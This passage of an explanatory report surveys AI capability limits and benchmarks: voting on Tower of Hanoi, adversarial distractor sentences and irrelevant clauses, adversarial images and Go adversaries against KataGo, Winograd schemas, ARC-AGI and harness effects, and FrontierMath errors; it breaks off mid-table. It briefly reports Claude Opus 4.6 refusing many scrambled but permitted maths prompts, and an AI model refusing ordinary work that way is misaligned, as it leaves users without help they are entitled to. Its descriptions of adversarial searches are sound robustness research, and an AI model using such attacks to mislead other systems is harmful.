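A simple calculation shows why this can work. Suppose each answer is right with probability 0.99, the errors are independent, and the majority decides.

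| Answers per move | Probability of a wrong majority | Probability of a perfect solution with 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | practically 0 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.003% |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 70% |
| 9 | 0.00000001 | 99% |

Nine times the computation turns a task that is almost certain to fail into one that nearly always succeeds. But voting works only if errors are mostly accidental, because it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Sinha and colleagues also found that combining the outputs of several attempts did not match the gains from a larger model on their running-total task. Breaking a task into separate requests may matter as much as the vote, since a model that sees only the current position can't imitate its earlier mistakes.

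The Cognizant result is good evidence that overcoming the failure at eight disks does not require a new kind of model. But people supplied the decomposition, as they had for SCAN, so the result does not show that a model working alone would find it. Tower of Hanoi is also unusually easy to divide, because the right next move depends only on a simple rule and the current position. In River Crossing with five pairs and a boat for three, choosing the next crossing is the difficult part, and a vote among models that can't do it would help little.

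More recent models have improved at long tasks that nobody divides up for them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models whose accuracy collapsed on Apple's puzzles. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. These tasks are more forgiving than Apple's because a model can test its program and fix errors, whereas one wrong move ruins a Hanoi solution.

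## Altered and adversarial test items

Controlled tasks expose a limit by making problems harder. In adversarial tests, researchers look for changes that make a model fail but leave the problem about equally hard for a person. They do this in three ways. They can alter existing test items by a fixed recipe, such as adding a sentence. They can have people write new items while trying them out on a model, and keep the ones it gets wrong. They can also have a program search a huge number of possible inputs for one that causes an error.

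How the test items are made affects what a score means. A fixed recipe for altering items doesn't depend on the model, so the score measures how well the model handles that kind of alteration. In the other two designs, the items come from the model's mistakes, so they prove that a failure exists but not that it is common.

### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, altered items from SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer is always a stretch of the paragraph. The score, F1, rewards partly correct answers. If p is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, and r is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave, then

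F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

If the correct answer is "John Elway" and a model answers "Elway", its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. This gives an F1 score of 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

Their main recipe adds one sentence to the end of the paragraph:

1. A program changes key words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
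2. It picks a false answer of roughly the right type, here "Central Park".
3. It turns the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Paid workers correct the grammar and throw out sentences that contradict the right answer.

Each question ended up with as many as five such sentences, and Jia and Liang counted only the one that lowered the score most. The average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because people had several chances to make a mistake on each question. With one sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, so the added sentences hardly misled them.

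Jia and Liang also searched automatically for any ten-word sequence, grammatical or not, that would distract a model. The average F1 of four models fell to 6.7. The sequences the search found were gibberish that reused words from the question.

The models seemed to be matching words instead of working out which sentence answered the question. Jia and Liang hoped their results would motivate models that understand language more precisely. Figures collected by Bowman (2021) in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* show that scores did improve quickly. The last row of the table gives Jia and Liang's results for people.

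| System | Year | Ordinary SQuAD | Most harmful sentence | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (the best of the 16 on ordinary SQuAD) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |
| People | 2017 | 93 | 80 | 89 |

The 2017 models learned the task from scratch, while BERT and XLNet were pretrained first. Pretraining was a general advance rather than a fix for distracting sentences, but within two years it had helped cut the gap to a perfect score from 61 points to 31. The newer models also had a different architecture, so the table doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture.

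Because the recipe is so simple, a model trained on the altered paragraphs may learn to spot the added sentence. Other researchers later produced more varied sentences to prevent this, according to *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019).

### Irrelevant clauses in school mathematics

Seven years after Jia and Liang, a team at Apple applied a similar idea to much stronger models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers.

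Changing only the names and numbers had little effect on the strongest models. GPT-4o's score fell from 95.0% to 94.9%, while the score of a smaller model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some models' training data had included the original problems. But they concede that these declines would not be significant under a different statistical test, which Ivanova and colleagues prefer.

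Adding an irrelevant clause hurt performance far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Altered names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
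|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The last row, for the reasoning model o1-preview, is the most informative. The model's score didn't fall when two relevant clauses were added to a problem, but it fell 15 points when one irrelevant clause was added, so problem length can't explain the drop.

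Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models probably copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. When they put eight solved problems with irrelevant clauses in the prompt, the two models they report on did no better. They took this as a sign of deeper issues that neither examples nor fine-tuning would easily mitigate. But some of the weaker models improved a lot when the eight examples were solved versions of the test question without the irrelevant clause, which suggests that the diagnosis was too general.

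Some of the clauses meant to be irrelevant can also be read as relevant. One problem gives the prices of loaves and muffins and asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins, "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The official answer, $60, ignores the donation. The o1 models excluded the donated items and answered $39. A pupil might do the same, assuming that a teacher wouldn't mention the donation for no reason.

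### What newer models do with such clauses

Apple did not release its irrelevant clauses, so testing newer models requires writing new ones. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with new clauses. Opus wrote 945 usable clauses, and accuracy fell about as much as in Apple's test. GPT-5.5 then removed every clause that a reasonable solver might take into account. On the 117 that remained, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, a drop not statistically distinguishable from zero.

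GPT-4o is the same model that lost 32 points in Apple's test, so two years of progress can't explain its recovery. The post concludes that the clauses were ambiguous and that the models had made a sensible guess about what the questioner meant, which would make the limit a test artefact.

That may be right, but the audit can't establish it, because a language model did the auditing. GPT-5.5 may have removed the clauses that tend to mislead language models, and then the drop would disappear whatever its cause. In a second audit, Opus kept 36% of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 had kept 12%. The two often disagreed, but the drop disappeared under both. The sample is also small, at 117 problems, so a score near 95% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Human auditors, like the workers who checked Jia and Liang's sentences, would settle the question better.

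Ambiguity doesn't explain every failure of this kind. heise online's *Cats irritate reasoning models* describes a Stanford study that used the cheaper DeepSeek V3 to search automatically for sentences that make reasoning models answer incorrectly. One that worked was a remark that cats sleep almost all the time, which is clearly irrelevant to a calculation. In a smaller test, *BanglaMATH* (2025) added two distractors to each of 60 school problems in Bangla, and the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20%.

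Training can reduce the effect of irrelevant context. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) generated problems with precisely controlled distractors and found that training on problems with strong distractors also helped with problems unlike those in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues had doubted that fine-tuning would be enough.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied the internal workings of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, using clauses they had re-created. They traced the failure to the stage at which the model chooses which operations to perform. Strengthening part of its attention mechanism by a single factor, without retraining, corrected its answers to about half of the problems it had failed. This adjustment would be very unlikely to work if the model had no way of ignoring a clause,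 so the result is evidence that it has that ability. The result doesn't settle whether the clauses were ambiguous, because the same adjustment might also work on a model that had interpreted an ambiguous clause as relevant.

Rewriting the text of a problem, without adding anything to it, now reveals differences between models more than a limit they share. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled problems from the AIME mathematics competition in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word or interleaving two problems, and explained the rule in the prompt. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro coped well. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, which lowers its score but shows little about its ability. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Some of that loss may come from the token limit, because unscrambling a problem uses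 tokens and Golikov and colleagues counted any answer that reached 32,000 tokens as wrong.

Golikov and colleagues also had models solve several ordinary problems in one answer. All the open models did worse on the last problem than when it was given alone. They argue that future architectures need a way to clear earlier reasoning out of the model's working context. The proprietary models declined less in this test too, so a new architecture may not be the only remedy. However, their developers don't publish enough about them to explain the difference.

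### Test sets made from one model's mistakes

Some benchmarks contain only questions that people wrote to make a particular model fail and that the model answered incorrectly. The writer sees the model's answer to each question immediately and usually earns more if it is wrong.

Bowman points out that a model must score zero on a test set made only of its own mistakes, however good it is. Someone can build such a set as long as the model makes any mistakes. Suppose model A answers 99% of all questions correctly and model B only 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made from A's mistakes, A gets 0% and B gets about 60%, so the far weaker model scores higher. Models that resemble A will also do badly, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

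The argument applies to people as well. Annotators often disagree about language because the questions are matters of judgement, and the benchmark counts the majority's answer as correct. A careful person will sometimes side with the minority, and would score 0% on a test made only of those cases. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such test sets are meaningless as measures of ability. Researchers have nevertheless cited these scores as evidence that language models ignore negation or understand nothing. Selecting the items with weaker models avoids the automatic zero but can still distort scores by any amount.

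A milder form of this bias affects Jia and Liang's main result, because they picked the most harmful of several sentences for each model. The same selection lowered human scores by about 10 points. Their test with one random sentence avoids this bias, and ReasoNet's score still fell from 81 to 50.

Collections of a model's mistakes are still useful for other purposes. A single valid item proves that the model makes that error. If many of the items involve, say, negation, a researcher can measure how often the model fails on new questions with negation, written without checking them against the model first. If writers need five tries to defeat one model and a hundred to defeat its successor, the successor has probably improved, even though both would score zero on the resulting tests. Comparing two models that played no part in the collection is more defensible than quoting either one's score,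 but the items still favour whichever is less like the model they were collected against.

### Small changes to images

Researchers have known since 2013 that an image classifier can recognise a picture but misclassify a copy that people cannot distinguish from the original. They make the copy by searching for tiny changes to many pixels that together mislead the classifier. Jia and Liang describe this sensitivity to meaningless changes as the opposite of the fault they found in reading models, which overlooked changes that altered the meaning.

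A simplified classifier shows why a search can succeed where random noise fails. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight, adds the results, and chooses a label according to the sum. All the weights have the same size m, but some are positive and some negative. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the most harmful change moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction hurts, and the sum shifts by

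ε × m × n.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by only about ε × m × √n. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 values, so the chosen change shifts the sum about 388 times as much as a random one. Real classifiers behave approximately like simple sums when the changes are small enough. Developers would therefore learn little about this weakness from testing a classifier on ordinary or noisy pictures.

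The best-known defence is adversarial training. For each training picture x with label y, the algorithm first searches for the small change δ that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the changed picture. It looks for the θ that minimises the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ within the permitted size.

If each search takes ten steps, training requires roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. This defence also offers no guarantee against kinds of change that the search did not include. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe it as somewhat effective but computationally demanding. A classifier that resists such changes may also be less accurate on ordinary pictures.

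Changing the architecture has not clearly helped either. Most older classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that found image transformers modestly more robust, and others that dispute this. More than ten years after the discovery of adversarial inputs, the paper still listed image classifiers among the systems that fail catastrophically on them.

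### Losing positions in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. Go programs seemed more likely to be robust because an attacker can only make legal moves, the best programs are far stronger than any human, and they learn by self-play, which in idealised versions leads to a strategy no opponent can exploit.

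Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the scoring rules in use. This tactic won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the adversary took only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

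Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a fixed rule about passing and retrained the adversary, which then learned to lure KataGo into leaving a large ring-shaped group open to capture. The adversary won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, more than KataGo needs for superhuman play. With ten million steps per move (and without the fixed rule), KataGo still lost 72% of games, so more computation reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

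Human amateurs could beat the adversary, but it exploited a weakness in its opponent that other leading Go programs shared. Human experts learned to exploit the same weakness without a computer's help.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, each first against old adversaries and then against new ones trained specifically to beat the defended program.

| Defence | Against old adversaries | Against new adversaries |
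|---|---|---|
| Include ring positions in KataGo's training | Never lost to the original | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 search steps |
| Alternate nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few percent | Lost 81% at 512 steps; lost 42% to another at 65,536 |
| Replace the convolutional network with a transformer | Lost 2.5% at 512 steps | Lost 78% at 65,536 |

Each of the new adversaries used some variant of the ring. Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 steps with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Attacking often took much less compute than defending. The adversary that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the compute that went into the defended program.

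The third defence, which used a transformer, also tested one explanation for the weakness. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn to use local patterns to judge whether a group is safe, and that these patterns fail for large rings. If that were the whole cause, the transformer should not have been vulnerable, but it was. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself has little reason to explore positions that all the copies misjudge. They have not shown this, and they don't rule out that a deeper transformer or another architecture would work.

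One of their proposed remedies is to find attacks with less compute and train on far more of them, which is largely a matter of scale. Another is to replace ordinary self-play with procedures that train against many different strategies, which would be closer to a conceptual advance. A third would let KataGo keep adapting while opponents look for weaknesses. Knowing which positions KataGo gets wrong isn't enough to tell which of these remedies would work. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so a 2026 version may do better.

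### Old attacks and new ones

Distracting sentences became much less effective against reading models as pretraining improved, while image classifiers and Go programs stayed vulnerable despite defences aimed at the exact failure. These results come from different kinds of tests, so they don't show that more training cures failures only in language. The later reading models were tested on distracting sentences produced by a 2017 method. KataGo likewise never lost to the original adversary once its training included ring positions. The discouraging results in Go came from adversaries that had trained against the defended program.

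Language models look less robust when someone searches for new failures. The remark about sleeping cats came from such a search, and Tseng and colleagues list large language models among the systems that fail on adversarial inputs. The scores Bowman collected for BERT and XLNet do not cover Jia and Liang's unrestricted word search, the attack that lowered F1 to 6.7.

These cases may still differ in how well training prepares a model for them. Telling ABC from NBC, or domestic from foreign, is useful almost everywhere in ordinary text, so pretraining gives a model plenty of practice at it. Ordinary photographs contain no pixel changes chosen to mislead a classifier, and games between strong Go programs rarely produce the fatal rings. But a lack of examples can't fully explain the failures in Go, because KataGo had many ring positions to learn from and still failed on variants that Tseng and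 colleagues consider easy for humans.

A fairer comparison would run a new search for errors against each generation of a system and record how much effort it takes to find one that a person wouldn't make. By that standard, the Go defences achieved something. The original adversary beat undefended KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 search steps. Against the network that had been through nine rounds of defence, a new adversary won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096, and further training had stopped improving it.

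## Benchmarks built around a missing ability

Some researchers design a benchmark around a theory of what current methods lack, whereas an adversarial test collects whatever failures a search can find. They name an ability, write questions that should be unanswerable without it, and predict that scores will stay low until a method has that ability. An ordinary benchmark such as ImageNet involves no such prediction, and a higher score means a better image classifier, however it was achieved.

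The prediction makes high scores harder to interpret than low ones. When scores rise, either the new systems have the ability or the questions never required it, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema Challenge. Here is the best-known item:

"The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." What is too big?

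The answer is the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. People find this easy because they know that an object has to be smaller than its container. Every question is paired with a nearly identical one whose answer is the other noun, so a program that always picks the same noun for both gets exactly half the questions right.

Levesque and his co-authors thought that anything that answered a series of such questions correctly was very probably thinking in the full sense in which people think. They also knew that bad items were easy to write. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", only the women can be pregnant, so a program can work out who "they" refers to without knowing why people stop taking pills.

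For years, programs did little better than guessing on the Winograd schema test. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first to beat chance scored 57.1% on 285 examples in 2018, and a year later a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, reached 90.1%. Microsoft's DeBERTa then scored 96% on the version in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. This score is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the SuperGLUE version asks whether a pronoun refers to a given noun, and always choosing the more common answer would score about 65%.

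*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the successful systems as large pretrained transformers fine-tuned on problems of this kind. They had no hand-built store of common-sense facts and no separate reasoning program.

Some researchers think the Winograd schema test itself is flawed. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* compares it to the Turing test, whose weaknesses a program can also exploit without having human-level intelligence. One proposed fix was to make the program choose the right explanation for its answer from a list. But that makes good questions even harder to write, and letting programs write their own explanations would make the answers harder to mark.

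The original claim may also have been wrong. Ordinary text contains a lot of information about trophies, suitcases and sizes, and a model that has learned it may know enough to resolve a pronoun but still be unable to think through an unfamiliar situation. On this view, the systems do have some common sense, but passing the test does not require the other abilities involved in human thinking. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of Levesque's original co-authors, now describe the sentences more cautiously, as ones that "seem to require" common-sense knowledge.

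In either case, the test was a poor guide to the advance that removed the failure. That advance, pretraining on large amounts of text, came from general work on language models and not from a theory of common sense. It also made reading models less vulnerable to Jia and Liang's distracting sentences.

### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted a test that developers could not pass by adding practice. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because enough training data can buy almost any amount of it. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weighting terms, his formula is

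intelligence = average over tasks of [ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ].

Priors are what the system knows about the task beforehand, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high when the test situations differ greatly from those in training. Suppose two systems master the same task, which has a generalisation difficulty of 100 in some unit of information. If one needed priors and experience totalling 50 and the other needed 1,000, the first scores 2 and the second 0.1, although they are equally skilled. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which no general procedure can find.

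Defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills is open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word.

Chollet's benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, is designed to hold priors and experience constant. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to fill with yellow every area enclosed by green lines. The puzzles require only basic knowledge of objects, shapes and numbers, and each has its own rule.

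Chollet did not think that any existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, could handle the test. He sketched a solution based on program synthesis, in which a computer writes programs to fit examples. It would need:

1. A language for expressing any rule in the puzzles, built from the basic knowledge people start with.
2. A search for programs in that language that reproduce the examples, reusing pieces of earlier solutions.
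3. A way of choosing among the programs that fit, such as preferring the simplest.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules. In one, a key gives a colour for shapes with one hole, two holes and so on, and the solver counts the holes in the other shapes to decide their new colours. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the benchmarks, people spend an average of about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds on one from the second.

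### What raised the scores on the grid puzzles

The foundation's own paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the competition results up to 2025. The competitors ran their systems on puzzles they could not see in advance.

| Competition | Benchmark | Winning score | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% | Program search |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | Test-time training |
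| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | Synthetic puzzles and test-time training |

The 2020 winner was the closest to Chollet's sketch. It tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations and kept those that reproduced the examples. This was a crude form of program synthesis that did not learn which programs to try. Similar systems dominated the next three years but did not solve the benchmark.

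Test-time training instead updates the model's parameters, which normally stay fixed once training ends. The system makes extra examples from the puzzle it is given, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and trains briefly on them before answering. It picked up a skill from a few examples, as Chollet had rightly said systems should. But it did so mostly not in the way he expected, because it learned a set of parameter changes rather than a program.

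Long reasoning brought an even larger jump. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on a held-out set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models without such reasoning still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This is good evidence that larger pretraining runs alone would not have removed the failure.

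Whether this was the advance Chollet predicted depends on how broadly one reads his prediction. He suggested at the time that o3 was in effect searching through programs written in ordinary language. In its chain of thought, a model does often propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another. But if any trial and error in words counts as program search, it is hard to think of a success that would have contradicted his prediction.

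Smaller systems got part of the way by quite different routes. ARC Prize gave its 2025 paper awards to three of them:

- The Tiny Recursive Model has only about 7 million parameters and repeatedly improves its own answer. It reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.
- SOAR uses a language model to write programs and then fine-tunes the model on the record of its own search. It reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1, and is the nearest of the three to Chollet's idea.
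- CompressARC has no pretraining at all. It trains on a single puzzle, looking for a short description of it, and solved about 20 to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

These results make it hard to argue that any one idea was necessary. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) concludes that compositional representations and learning to learn are "necessary for high performance", based on the success of systems that combine program synthesis with adaptation at test time. Their success shows at most that the combination is sufficient. More usefully, the survey found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, so the percentage of puzzles solved leaves out much of what Chollet wanted to measure.

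### Practising for a test of novelty

By March 2026, The Decoder considered both grid benchmarks effectively saturated. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that some of the progress came from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, very little in the real test is new to the model. The private test puzzles were unique but too similar to the public ones to rule this out.

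Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or any colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. The model had clearly seen ARC-AGI material in training, but the test doesn't show how much this contributed to its score.

The newest result on ARC-AGI-2 comes from a competition without internet access, so entrants couldn't use the leading commercial models. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, reports that the foundation announced a winning score of 91.25% on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen achieved it with open-source AI and support from the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for a grand prize that nobody had won.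 A year earlier, the best entry had scored 24%.

Under Chollet's definition, heavy practice would count against a system, because practice adds to experience in the denominator of his formula, but the score on a grid puzzle is not adjusted for practice.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the still puzzles with small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, presses one of a few keys or clicks a cell, and sees what changes. Nobody explains the controls or the aim. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by playing. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted that success would require new capabilities in exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment.

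The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful human finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the level is worth

(h / a)²,

up to a cap slightly above full marks. Taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, and taking ten times as many would earn 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

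These rules produce lower scores than many readers would expect. A model that finished only the first level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%. If it needed five times as many actions, the most that the official test allows, it would score about 0.3%. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. It might have finished the first level of most games inefficiently, or played well in a few games and made no progress in the rest.

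Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two completed it. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that every game passed this check, not that a typical person would finish them all. A game that only a fifth of the public could complete would still have a 62% chance of being kept. OpenAI later estimated from the records of play that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

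### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

The foundation at first refused to give models any special harness, the software around a model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools. It had found that a hand-built harness could raise Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game and leave it at 0.0% on another. People had built the harness with strategies for games they knew, and those strategies did not transfer to other games.

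But the plain official harness also affected scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test, where the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

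OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of deletion, so that a summary replaced the older part of a long conversation. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the foundation later ran a similar comparison itself.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how the model, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, performed on 55 non-public games. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

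| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning made almost no difference when the model had better memory, but it helped a good deal when the model didn't, perhaps because the model had to reconstruct more at each turn. The best Adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run.

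The comparison doesn't show how much each of the two changes contributed. But if the model really did no private reasoning at the setting in the first row, there was none to preserve, and the gain of more than 60 points must have come from keeping better track of the conversation. For at least one version of Astra, most of the apparent limit under the Standard harness would then be due to elicitation.

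The harness cannot explain the improvement from Sol to Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although they came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain for one generation of models.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which change in training produced the jump. ARC Prize noticed that Astra's notes were unusually precise and used a shorthand Astra had made up for each game's objects and rules. In a separate test with a tool for running code, Astra wrote a small library of programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols in the maze game. This looks rather like Chollet's program synthesis, except that a general language model wrote the programs, in an ordinary programming language. Astra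 didn't use those tools to get the two scores above, so the resemblance doesn't show that writing programs caused the jump.

### What the scores say about general intelligence

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is open-ended. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

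The foundation conceded that it had been wrong to expect models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could complete the games. With the Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Models seemed either not to understand a game at all or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

Counting actions leaves out most of the denominator in Chollet's definition, though. It covers experience within a game but not what a model learned beforehand, including any practice on similar games. It also leaves out cost. The best Adapter run cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

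Critics have concentrated on the harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Adapter as proprietary software that rival developers can't use. The Next Web says it relies on documented features open to any developer, which fits OpenAI's account of the two settings. The disagreement is partly about wording, because anyone building on OpenAI's models can switch the features on, but a rival would have to build its own equivalent, as some apparently have. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with an Nvidia harness, and Strands Agents claims 99.95% for the same model with its own harness. The foundation has not verified the Strands Agents figure, and neither result shows whether the harness would work as well on games its designers had never seen.

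A better argument for taking the lower score seriously is that the foundation had named memory as one of the abilities the games would require, and the Adapter supplies part of it from outside the model. The lower score, 62.7%, is the right one for comparing the model with its rivals using the same simple equipment. The Adapter score seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers remembered their earlier thoughts and the Standard harness prevented the models from doing so. The foundation now publishes both scores.

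*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that, even with only one harness, a benchmark tied to a particular class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude at those puzzles and not general intelligence. The history of ARC-AGI gives this some support, because the foundation has had to replace the test twice. The foundation defends the replacements by saying that the benchmark is meant to measure whatever gap remains between machines and people, and that this gap changes. The series is therefore useful for finding the next weakness, but a low score on a new version is weak evidence that the weakness will last, since the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six months.

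### Ceilings made of faulty questions

Even when a test requires the right ability, faulty questions can make a perfect score impossible. Apple's unsolvable River Crossing puzzles were one example, and experts who write test questions make such mistakes too.

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so checking one takes a lot of work. Epoch AI had mathematicians review every problem and then review a random subsample again. In the second round, they found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

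That estimate affected what people inferred from failures. Epoch AI later estimated that fewer than 70% of the problems were within reach of the models of the time. It allowed for 10% of the problems being faulty, which seemed cautious because it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. That left 20% that were probably too hard for those models.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, released on 12 June, gives the outcome of the human checking that followed. The totals before the update can be calculated from its figures.

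| Part of the benchmark | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
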